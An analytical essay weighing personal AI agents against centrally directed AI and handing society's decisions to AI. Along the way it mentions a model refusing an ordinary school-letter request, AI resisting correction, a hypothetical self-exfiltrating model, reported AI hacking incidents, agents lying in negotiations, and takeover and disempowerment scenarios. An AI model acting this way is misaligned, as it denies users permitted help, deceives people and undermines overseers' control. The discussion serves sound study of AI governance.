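# Individually Steered AI or Central Automation: Which Would Leave People in Charge?

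## Two visions of people's place in a world of advanced AI

Individually steered AI and central automation are two ways to organize a world in which AI can do most of the work people do now. Individually steered AI is an AI agent that takes its goals from one person, no matter who owns the computers it runs on. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone, such as buying, negotiating or writing software. Under central automation, a few companies or governments direct AI to do most valuable work and support people from the proceeds. Researchers, company heads and political writers disagree about which would leave people in charge of their own lives and of the institutions that govern them. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

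In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short open letter published on 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an AI that would know them well and help them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with the vision of others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He argued from history that technology had freed most people from the subsistence farming that occupied nine in ten of them two hundred years ago, and that progress came from individuals following their own aspirations.

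"Dole" is an opponent's word, and Zuckerberg named nobody who held the view. The technology site VentureBeat took his target to be OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But OpenAI's slogans are hard to tell apart from Zuckerberg's. The same article noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted about a year earlier that each person would eventually have "a personal AI team". OpenAI has since set up a small team to study the problem, and its head, Ball (2026), wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the team's overarching question is how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency.

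By November 2026, AI companies were publicly arguing over handover, the deliberate transfer of final decisions about society from people to AI. *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Altman spoke against it on 18 November and that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, followed with an essay on 22 November. According to *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Wang's essay returned to Zuckerberg's contrast between empowering people and replacing their agency. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said some staff at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, thought humanity should in many cases hand over authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to attribute such a view to him.

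### Four questions that the slogans run together

"Personal" and "central" each combine several claims. How a proposed arrangement would affect people's influence depends on who gives the AI its goals, who owns the model and the computers, whether the AI helps people work or replaces them, and who makes the final decisions.

Goals come from the user when a person tells an agent to cut an electricity bill or find a flat near a school, and the agent then works towards that and nothing else. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer letter of August 2026, Zuckerberg promised agents that share the user's goals and values, subject to legal and safety boundaries. Somebody has to draw those boundaries, so steering comes in degrees. A case from web browsers shows how much the limits can matter. In 2019 Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser, the small add-on programs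 that include ad blockers. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the change: an extension could previously inspect each request that a web page made and cancel it on the spot, and under the new rules it had to hand the browser a list of filtering rules in advance, with a cap on their number. Google banned no ad blocker. Users went on telling their blockers what to block, and the blockers could do less about it. (Google defended the change on grounds of security and speed, and developers dispute how much blocking power it cost.)

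People who steer an AI do not necessarily own it. Most agents run on a provider's computers, and the provider decides which outside services they may call, as Gamba and colleagues note. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter let individuals steer the AI but left the "massive infrastructure" to Meta, along with glasses that would see and hear what the wearer does. The main alternative is a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Downloaders do not receive everything that went into making the model, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. But a person with a copy at home can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the original or changes its behaviour.

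Both personal agents and centrally directed AI can help people or replace them, although Zuckerberg associates personal agents with helping and central direction with replacing. If a shopkeeper tells her own agent to do the accounts and stops paying a bookkeeper, an individually steered agent has helped its user and replaced someone else. Zuckerberg himself expects small numbers of people with such agents to run companies at significant scale, and he counts on a larger number of companies to keep people in work. Conversely, a health service could set the goals of a single AI for all its doctors and use it to make them better at their jobs.

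The quarrel of November 2026 was mainly about who has the last word. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei's defence rested on a distinction between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The distinction is sound as far as it goes, since people often delegate without giving up authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation could fail, says the difference depends on whether people can still change objectives, rules and authority afterwards. It also describes how delegation could leave people with authority only on paper, because each transfer of a decision to a more reliable machine is reasonable but the transfers together weaken the institutions through which people challenge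 decisions.

Altman worried about whether people should willingly let AI decide humanity's direction. Wang's concern was that they might be unable to keep control, because AI systems that build their own successors could advance too fast for anyone to steer. A parliament could vote never to hand power to AI and still lose control of events if its members could no longer follow what the AIs were doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

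The answers to the four questions can combine in many ways. The table sets out five imagined arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who gives the AI its goals? | Who owns the model and computers? | Does it help people work or replace them? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent that one company hosts | The user, within the company's limits | The company | Helps the user; may replace people the user would have paid | The user on each task; the company on what the agent can do |
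| Personal agent with open weights on a home computer | The user | The user, who holds a copy | Helps the user; may replace people the user would have paid | The user, under the law |
| One AI for all the doctors in a health service | The health service | The service or its supplier | Helps the doctors | The service, and the government above it |
| Central automation under an elected government | The government | The government or a few companies | Replaces most workers | Voters, for as long as they can change course |
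| Central automation after a handover | The AI | A few companies or governments, on paper | Replaces most workers | The AI |

Meta offers a personal agent that individuals steer but one company hosts and owns, so an argument against central direction does not by itself answer an argument against central ownership. The two forms of central automation might feel identical from day to day. People would have the same income, free time and medical care in both, but they could vote for something else only under the elected government. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects to handover because people would be comfortably maintained in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and she finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean there.

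### Two senses of human empowerment

Human empowerment is people's ability to shape their own lives and, together, the institutions that govern them. A person can gain control over their own life while losing influence over those institutions, or the reverse.

The distinction dates back at least to 1819, when the political writer Benjamin Constant gave a lecture in Paris, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. Constant argued that the citizens of ancient republics shared directly in collective power by voting on laws, judging magistrates and deciding on war, while the community closely regulated their private lives. Modern people prize private independence, the freedom to choose their profession, their religion and how they spend their time. They also live in large states where one citizen's influence is too small to notice. Constant thought this made modern liberty vulnerable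 in its own way, because people absorbed in private pursuits might surrender their "right to share in political power too easily", and those in power would gladly spare them every trouble except "obeying and paying".

Constant did not want people to choose between political and private liberty. He thought political liberty guaranteed private liberty, and he compared someone who gave it up to a man who lives on the first floor and does not care that the house stands on sand. His argument applies to personal agents with little change. An agent that manages a person's money, health and correspondence greatly increases that person's private independence. But whether the person will still have it next year depends on decisions by companies and governments, and influence over those decisions is empowerment in the collective sense.

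Email is one example. In the early years of spam, volunteers kept shared blocklists of the addresses that sent it, and any mail server operator could subscribe. The lists made some serious mistakes, occasionally blocking whole ranges of addresses that included innocent senders. But Gamba and colleagues stress that the criteria were fairly open, that senders had a procedure for getting off a list, and that people fought over the rules in public forums and in court. In the mid-2000s, criminals began sending spam from large networks of hijacked computers. The big mail providers responded with machine-learning filters trained on all their customers' mail. These filters worked much better, but they gave senders no reason when a message failed to arrive. The industry now coordinates its standards in a body with restricted membership and unpublished proceedings. Ordinary users have far cleaner inboxes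 than they did twenty years ago, but if a small charity's newsletter disappears, neither the user nor the charity has an open forum in which to contest the rule that removed it.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI agents. Gamba and colleagues compared four technologies, mostly in the United States and Europe, and they say the history of spam does not settle whether better filtering required the loss of public challenge. Their ad-blocking case suggests that the loss was not necessary. Firefox kept the older rules for extensions, and a blocker there that relies on community-run lists stops a far wider range of advertising than Chrome's built-in standard does. The comparison does establish that improvement for each user is no evidence that users as a group have kept any influence.

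Giving one person more private choice can also leave others with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates grid worlds in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant had no goal of harming the bystander, but its help reduced the bystander's agency in between 27 and 96 per cent of the environments, depending largely on its objective and how capable it was. Grid worlds are very simple, so these percentages don't predict what would happen in real cities or markets. But they show that an assistant can disempower bystanders through ordinary help, even when it is loyal to its user.

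A single figure for "human agency" would hide how unevenly people might share it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence), and notes that the scale leaves open how that influence is distributed. A world in which a few thousand people direct all the AIs, and everyone else lives on what they are given, could score well.

### One holder of power or many

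Two further terms describe the world as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent any challenge to itself. That body could be a government or an AI. In a multipolar world, several or many actors hold powerful AI and none can dictate to the rest.

Central automation corresponds only loosely to a singleton, and individually steered AI to a multipolar world, because the number of people who give instructions can differ from the number of actors who hold power. Zuckerberg's 2026 letter comes close to equating the two distinctions when it offers many competing agents as the safeguard against a "singular centralized superintelligence". But two rival states could each practise central automation at home, and the world would be multipolar. The world would be close to a singleton if billions of people each steered an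 agent on one company's computers, that company could disable any agent that threatened it, and no government could stop the company.

### The points on which the views part

The case for individually steered AI, as Meta makes it, is strong if steering an agent gives people real influence even when a company owns the model and sets its limits. Otherwise, supporters also need an argument about ownership or about rules that bind the owner.

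Much then depends on how AIs interact when there are many of them. Zuckerberg expects agents with competing interests to check each other, as firms and voters do. His critics expect coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but everyone ends up worse off. For example, every company might cut its safety testing a little because the others have. The outcome also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. A billion capable agents make the world safer if harm is easy to prevent, but wide access becomes very hard to justify if one user can cause damage that all the others cannot prevent.

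Dispersal also has to last, and Zuckerberg concedes in Meta's 2026 letter that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's computers might come to outweigh everyone else combined. Supporters of central direction face a problem of accountability. Constant compared elected representatives to a rich man's stewards, whom a prudent employer watches closely and can dismiss. It is unclear who could dismiss the holder of a superintelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state, because AI that replaces human labour and thought can weaken controls such as voting and consumer choice. They do not compare the two arrangements, but supporters of either one need to answer their argument. Mowshowitz (2026) holds in *Being Against Handoverism* that every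 alternative to handover he has seen is worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligence at all.

Even perfect evidence on all of this would not settle whether people should hand control to AI that outperforms them. According to Mills, people who favour giving AI more authority reason that once it demonstrably prevents disasters and cures diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Amodei answered in print that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Someone who accepts that answer will want people to keep final authority even if it means some loss of life and wealth, and will then have to say how much loss is acceptable.

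## The case for giving every person an AI to direct

Three people made prominent versions of this case in the second half of 2026: Zuckerberg in Meta's letter of 10 August, Altman in an interview in late October, and Ramez Naam, a technologist, clean-energy investor and science fiction writer, in essays and interviews from July onwards. All three want many people to have powerful AI, but for different reasons. Between them, they argue that people disagree about the good life, that knowledge and inventiveness are spread across many people, that a balance of power is safer than trusting a single holder, and that many AIs can correct each other's mistakes, whereas a single AI could not be corrected. An objection to one of these reasons may not apply to the others.

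### Disagreement about the good life

Zuckerberg starts from the fact that people want different things. "Humanity is not a monoculture," he writes, and an AI that tried to serve everyone would have to rank some people's values above others'. He therefore rejects the usual idea of alignment, which is to make an AI's goals match what people want. He argues that no technical advance can match one AI to people who want opposite things, so there can be no single benevolent superintelligence, however careful its makers. He wants each agent to share its user's goals instead. As an example of the wrong approach, he cites an unnamed leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

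This argument works well against a central authority that chooses people's goals for them, but less well against one that only supplies resources. A government that ran all the AI and paid everyone a generous income could let one person spend it on surfing and another on life in a monastery, much as a liberal state today enforces one code of law on citizens with very different values. Zuckerberg's argument also needs the claim that whoever directs the machines will sooner or later use them to favour some ways of life. That prediction about power is plausible, but disagreement about values does not establish it.

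Some critics dislike the way of life he describes for himself. His agent watches him train, monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to do. A pluralist can reply that nobody has to let an agent plan the baking, but that reply is weaker if schools, employers and other parents come to expect everyone to have an agent.

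Private choices are easier to hand to personal agents than shared ones. One agent can plan a vegetarian week while another plans a barbecue, but if two users want opposite things for the same street or from the same parliament, their agents cannot both succeed. Making each agent more loyal does not settle the dispute, so the people involved still need a way to vote or bargain.

### Scattered knowledge and invention

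The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for leaving decisions to the people on the spot in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will stand vacant for a month. Such facts are too numerous and short-lived to appear in a central planner's statistics, so in his view even a well-meaning planner lacks necessary information. Prices let people coordinate without pooling what they know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users around the world economise, although hardly any of them know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

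A central AI could take in far more information than any planning office could in 1945, including every payment and delivery. But part of Hayek's argument still holds, because some knowledge does not exist until a person faces a choice. A nurse may not know whether she would give up her Saturdays for 20% more pay until someone makes the offer.

Personal agents could also undermine this argument, though. They would collect knowledge about their users' health, money and ambitions that used to stay scattered, and a company that hosts billions of agents could have it all in one place. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fully private mode that Meta's letter promises, in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see the user's information. Zuckerberg compares it to WhatsApp's message encryption.

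Zuckerberg's version of the argument is more about invention than about allocating tin. He writes that major steps forward rarely come from established institutions alone, and that they came from brothers in a bicycle shop, a bookbinder's apprentice with no schooling and a kid in a garage. (The trade publication PPC Land identifies the first two examples as the Wright brothers and Michael Faraday.) The examples suggest that talent turns up where no committee would look for it. But they don't suggest that institutions are dispensable, since Faraday made his electrical discoveries at the Royal Institution in London, which had hired him as an assistant. Zuckerberg allows for this by writing "alone". His argument requires only that many people with powerful tools will try things that an institution would have turned down, which seems likely.

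He also predicts that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation. Computing power will always be finite, he reasons, so it makes little sense to use it to automate existing jobs if people can use it to invent enormously valuable things. That follows only if invention earns more from the same computers, and PPC Land found a counter-example in Meta's own accounts. Advantage+, the company's automated system for planning and buying advertising campaigns, reached annualized revenue of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026 by doing work that human media buyers used to do. Invention may overtake automation later, but for now automation pays extremely well, which gives the owner of the computers a strong incentive to use them for it.

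### A balance of power or a trusted holder

Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine only one person having a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford a more skilled lawyer. He makes the same argument about a business that alone has superintelligence, and about computer security, where the answer depends on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources. Each time he compares monopoly with equality. PPC Land points out that he skips the situation in between, where nearly everyone has access but some people have much more of it, as one would expect if users can pay for extra computing power.

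In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (July 2026), Naam compared a singleton, designed by the most trustworthy people who also happened to develop it first, with a "plural" world of broad access to many models. He argued from history that plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for their members' freedom and well-being, while the concentration of power in one person, government or group caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world too, but accepts them because he thinks the technology will improve life overall, as he thinks the printing press and the internet did.

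Naam also has family reasons for his view. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview with the publication Superalignment, Naam (2026) says his family left Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three. His father learned how much the government had lied only when he could read uncensored books in America.

Altman has made a similar argument in speeches. At an AI summit in India in 2026, he said concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous and warned against "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. In August he complained about people so focused on AI's risks that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

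Naam puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too powerful for a plural world, and he asks them for extremely strong evidence rather than hypotheticals. He says fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, while fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. This rule gives more weight to dangers that have already happened. People could not act on historical evidence of an AI permanently escaping human control, because they would already have lost control. The history could also make a singleton look less dangerous than it would be, because twentieth-century dictators needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and a ruler with capable AI might not. Naam's preference for a plural world is a reasonable starting point, but his rule gives too little weight to a mistake that nobody could undo.

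Naam says he would reconsider if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Because of the phrase "by itself", a terrorist who used an open-weight model to make a pathogen would not meet this condition, and neither would a war between states that each had powerful AI. The word "material" does not specify how large the risk must be. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is an expected loss of eight million lives, which many people would call material.

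The condition is also hard to apply alongside the July essay. If Naam discounts hypotheticals, the evidence that would persuade him might arrive only with the disaster. He could avoid this by naming in advance an observation that would change his mind, such as a model that copies itself out of a secure laboratory and then resists every attempt to remove it.

### Whether many AIs can check one another

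People make mistakes when they build complex systems, and a mistake in an AI's goals is especially hard to fix because the AI has a reason to resist correction. In a world with many AIs, someone else's AI might notice the mistake, and its users would have a motive to expose it and some power to resist the faulty AI. Nobody could challenge a singleton, so a mistake in its goals could last indefinitely, even if its builders were wise and honest.

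Altman gave his version of the case in a conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published on 29 October (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). He would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Altman said that society has many flaws but is remarkably robust because many people keep each other in check and work together. He had worried that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but teams of agents that check and compete with each other now seem more promising to him.

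"Slightly" matters because people can question an adviser who is a little cleverer than they are, and sometimes catch the adviser out. They would have much less chance with one a million times cleverer, and having a trillion of those would not obviously help. Altman seems to recognise this. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets and require safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Zuckerberg wants to give everyone superintelligence and proposes no such limit.

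Altman's argument also supports arrangements other than individually steered AI, because a trillion AIs might still check each other even if they all belonged to five companies. The case for giving every person an AI also requires that users direct the agents, a condition Zuckerberg includes. As a further check, he would like several leading AI companies to have models with different values. Naam would like the whole AI community to use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs.

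Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for a leading company to train powerful models and keep them for itself, because no outside system could then check them. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reported that on the day of the letter, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open a version of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Open weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission.

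Having AIs check one another works only if they differ. Models that learned from much the same data by much the same methods may share blind spots, so ten of them could approve the same mistake. They also need to be roughly equal in strength. Parekh, who has argued for a world of many AIs since 2024, wrote that year that a takeover by any one AI would be as remote as a takeover by any one human. But an AI, unlike a human, could make a million copies of itself. Zuckerberg has conceded that a self-improving AI might outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies that share its aims build enough computing power to keep up with self-improving AI, with people directing the great majority of that power toward their own goals. Under this plan, some of the world's largest companies would stay ahead together, and individuals would take part mainly as their customers.

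It is also unclear how far checks between AIs can replace alignment. Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust agents that work against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals. But checking that an agent booked the right train doesn't show users what it would do in a rare situation with a great deal at stake. Users also have little reason to notice harm to others, such as the bystanders whom helpful assistants disempowered in simulations by Yang and colleagues.

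Altman is more cautious on this point. He told Collison that isolating powerful models from the outside world works up to a point and that monitoring them works somewhat further. By Parekh's account, he thinks developers will eventually need real confidence that the models are aligned with the people who run them and want people to stay in control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that anyone can have such confidence. Fortune (2026) quoted his reply to Zuckerberg's letter. He noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked what made Meta think it or anyone else could control something exponentially more capable. His objection also applies to Altman's trillion AIs, which can keep a few disobedient members in check only if most of the others do what people want.

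Advocates of dispersal would still keep some central authority. Altman told OpenAI's staff in October about three possible endgames, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* and a fuller Chinese-language summary, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). An international body could inspect the most advanced developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The leading companies could merge. Or one company could get far enough ahead to stop the others. He leaned towards inspection and opposed letting one company dominate, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while the parties tried to agree. Zuckerberg would give Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models, and would give the government access to unfinished models so that it could secure critical systems.

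### Bargaining between personal agents

Loyal agents still need a way to deal with each other when their users' wishes conflict. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier proposed that they bargain. Krier leads a policy team at the AI company Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He suggests that an agent that knows what its user values could negotiate with other people's agents with almost no effort or expense. People could then reach agreement on many conflicts that are now too much trouble to negotiate over.

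The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, whose paper *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) considered cases in which one party's activity harms another, such as a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Coase showed that if bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on whichever arrangement is worth most to them in total, no matter which of them the law favours at the start. The law only determines who pays whom. Economists later called this the Coase theorem. It requires clear rights, enforceable agreements and costless bargaining, which means that finding the other parties and checking that they keep their word must also cost nothing. It also assumes that nobody can wreck a deal by bluffing and that the parties' wealth has little effect on what they would pay or accept.

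You On AI Field Guide's *Coasean Singularity* quotes Coase describing the theorem as a proposition about "a system which couldn't exist". He wanted economists to study transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing a deal, because they are why the law's choice matters so much.

Suppose a bar earns $600 a month from playing loud music late at night, and forty households live close enough to hear it. Each would pay up to $25 a month for quiet, or $1,000 in total, so quiet is worth $400 a month more than the music.

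If the neighbours have a legal right to quiet, the bar would have to pay them at least $1,000 for permission to earn $600, so it turns the music off. If the bar has the right to play, the neighbours can offer it $800, or $20 each, to stop. The bar ends up $200 better off than with the music, and each household pays $5 less than it was willing to pay for quiet. The street is quiet in both cases, as Coase's result predicts, but the neighbours are $800 a month worse off when the bar has the right.

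Bargaining also has a cost. Somebody has to knock on forty doors, agree on shares, chase late payers and check that the bar keeps its word. If that takes $12 worth of each household's time a month, the total is $480, which is more than the $400 the deal gains. Nobody makes the deal, and a bar with the right to play music keeps everyone awake. If agents can do the same work for 50 cents per household, the cost falls to $20 and the deal goes through.

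Agents could also make exceptions possible where today there is only a blanket rule. Suppose the neighbours have a right to quiet and a bar wants to host one late wedding, which is worth $300 to it. A nurse on early shifts would accept the noise for $40, and the other thirty-nine households would accept it for $4 each, so the bar would have to pay $196. Negotiating by hand would again cost $480, so the ban would stand. With agents, negotiating would cost $20, so the wedding could go ahead with $84 left over to share. No council official could have known about the nurse's shifts, which makes this a small example of Hayek's dispersed knowledge. I think allowing such exceptions is the most attractive part of Krier's proposal.

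But easy negotiation does not make people honest. In the monthly deal where the bar has the right to play, one household's agent could falsely say that its user doesn't mind the noise. The other thirty-nine can still raise up to $975, enough to pay the bar to stop, and the household gets its quiet for nothing. If seventeen households do this, the remaining twenty-three can raise only $575, which is too little, and the music continues. An agent acting only in its user's interests might well recommend this lie. If the bar needs everyone's consent for the wedding, the last household to agree can demand nearly all of the $84. A bar that expects its neighbours to pay for silence also has a reason to buy bigger speakers.

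The neighbours' wealth can matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose they hate the noise just as much but can spare only $10 a month each after rent and food. Together they can offer $400, which is less than the bar's $600 profit, so if the bar has the right to play, it will keep playing however good the agents are. If the neighbours have the right to quiet, their wealth matters less, because the bar has to pay them. If each household wants at least $20 to give up its quiet, the bar would have to pay $800, which is more than its profit, so the street stays quiet.

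| How people bargain | If the bar has the right to play | If the neighbours have the right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, at $12 per household | Music: a deal that gains $400 costs $480 to run | Quiet |
| Through agents, at $0.50 per household | Quiet, if the neighbours pay the bar about $800 | Quiet |
| Through agents, when each household can pay at most $10 but wants at least $20 to give up quiet | Music: the neighbours can raise only $400 | Quiet |

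Economists would call both outcomes in the last row efficient, because no further deal could make both sides better off. But people's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. If the neighbours were so poor that each would accept $14, the bar could buy the right to keep them awake for a total of $560. Many people would find that unfair, even though the neighbours had consented and their agents had served them well.

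Agents can make deals easier to reach, but they don't decide who starts with the right or the money. Legislators could give households a right to quiet or top up poor people's incomes, and either would do more for poor neighbours than a better negotiator would. Both measures depend on people being empowered collectively, so Krier's proposal is useful alongside politics but would be a poor replacement for it.

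The agents' cost and faithfulness are also uncertain. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, expects them to reduce transaction costs dramatically but says that the results depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. If the bar and all forty neighbours use agents from one company, that company is on both sides of the negotiation. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, envisions agents as "our faithful representatives" that can negotiate and verify cheaply. The hard part is keeping them faithful when somebody else would profit from a different deal.

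### Who profits from the argument

That worry applies to Meta in particular. PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's letter uses "balance of power" twenty-three times and never uses the word "advertising", although advertising had brought the company $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Meta also expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, and a personal agent for everyone on Earth would give that spending a purpose. Osmonbekov notes that Zuckerberg made nearly the same case in a newspaper article on 28 July, two days before Meta reported that its free cash flow had fallen by 91 per cent. The technology newsletter Platformer called the letter a "facile, self-serving manifesto".

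Whether an argument is true does not depend on who profits from it, and Hayek and Coase wrote decades before anyone sold personal agents. The other side can be suspected of commercial motives too. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, an essay by a software engineer, Duncan (2026) accuses a handful of companies of using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. If a commercial motive refuted Zuckerberg's argument, it would also refute the argument of any company that warns against open weights while selling access to a closed model.

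I think this answer works for arguments but not for promises. Anyone can judge the thought experiment about the lawyers without knowing who proposed it. But outsiders can't yet check whether Meta will build a private mode that it cannot see into, or whether its agents will recommend the best mattress rather than the one whose maker advertises most, so the speaker's interests and record are evidence on those points. As Duncan writes in a section heading, "A reference check is not an ad hominem". In 2018, for example, Meta acknowledged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Meta could reduce the need for trust by letting independent auditors examine the private mode, and by promising in its contract with users that no advertiser can pay to influence what an agent recommends.

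## The case for central direction and for handing decisions to AI

Critics of a centralised superintelligence often have three proposals in mind: that a few accountable bodies should develop and direct the strongest AI, that AI should do most of the work and everyone should share the proceeds, and that AI should eventually make society's final decisions. A person can accept some of these and reject others. An elected government could run the strongest AI and leave every political decision to voters, and thousands of separately owned AIs could take over governing without any central developer.

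In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued for concentrating development. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has defended a version in which companies hold the lead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes this "plan C" in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, companies that care about safety would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the time gained to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them.

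Buterin finds the tone of plan C wise and well-meaning, but he thinks it is in substance the same as openly domineering plans to win the AI race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up the building of something they call dangerous. Any developer can pass a test of good intentions that it sets for itself. A developer is accountable only if somebody outside the company can stop it, and plan C as Buterin describes it gives no outsider that power.

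Amodei saw sharing the proceeds more as something to prepare for than as a goal. As long as AI could do only 90 per cent of a job, he expected people to benefit from doing the remaining 10 per cent. In the long run, he thought AI would become so capable and cheap that the present economy would no longer make sense. He thought a large universal basic income might then be part of the answer, though probably a small part. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) later wrote that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for.

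Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026. Parekh reports that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

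Other people expect a handover without wanting one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer the permanent disempowerment of humanity but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Elon Musk feared in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labradors, and according to Parekh he has come to accept it. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the handover view. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published this, and "some version" could include both people who hope for a handover and people who are resigned to one, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many want it.

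### How a single authority could end a race

Bostrom gave the most general argument for a single authority, or "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He favoured the right kind of singleton because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI, and each can either test its system thoroughly or skip the tests. The company that finishes first gains 100 points if there is no accident, and the other gains nothing. If there is an accident, each company loses 200 points, whichever of them caused it. The chance of an accident is 2 per cent if both companies test and 10 per cent if either skips. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, but if only one skips, it always finishes first. The table gives one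 company's expected score.

| | The other company tests | The other company skips |
|---|---|---|
| This company tests | 45 | −20 |
| This company skips | 70 | 25 |

If both test, for instance, each company has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding an accident and then an even chance of the prize. That prospect is worth 49 points, and the 2 per cent risk of losing 200 points takes off 4, leaving 45. Skipping has a higher expected score whatever the other company does, so both skip and expect only 25 points each. A single body that owned both projects would expect 90 points in total from testing and 50 from skipping, so it would test. The two companies could try to agree by contract to test, but each would have to catch the other cheating and punish it in time.

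These sums leave out everyone outside the companies. An accident that loses the companies 400 points might lose the public a million, and a merged company would still ignore the public's loss when deciding how much to test. Removing the rival makes an authority more careful about its own losses, but it will be careful about other people's losses only if it happens to care about those people or if they can force it to.

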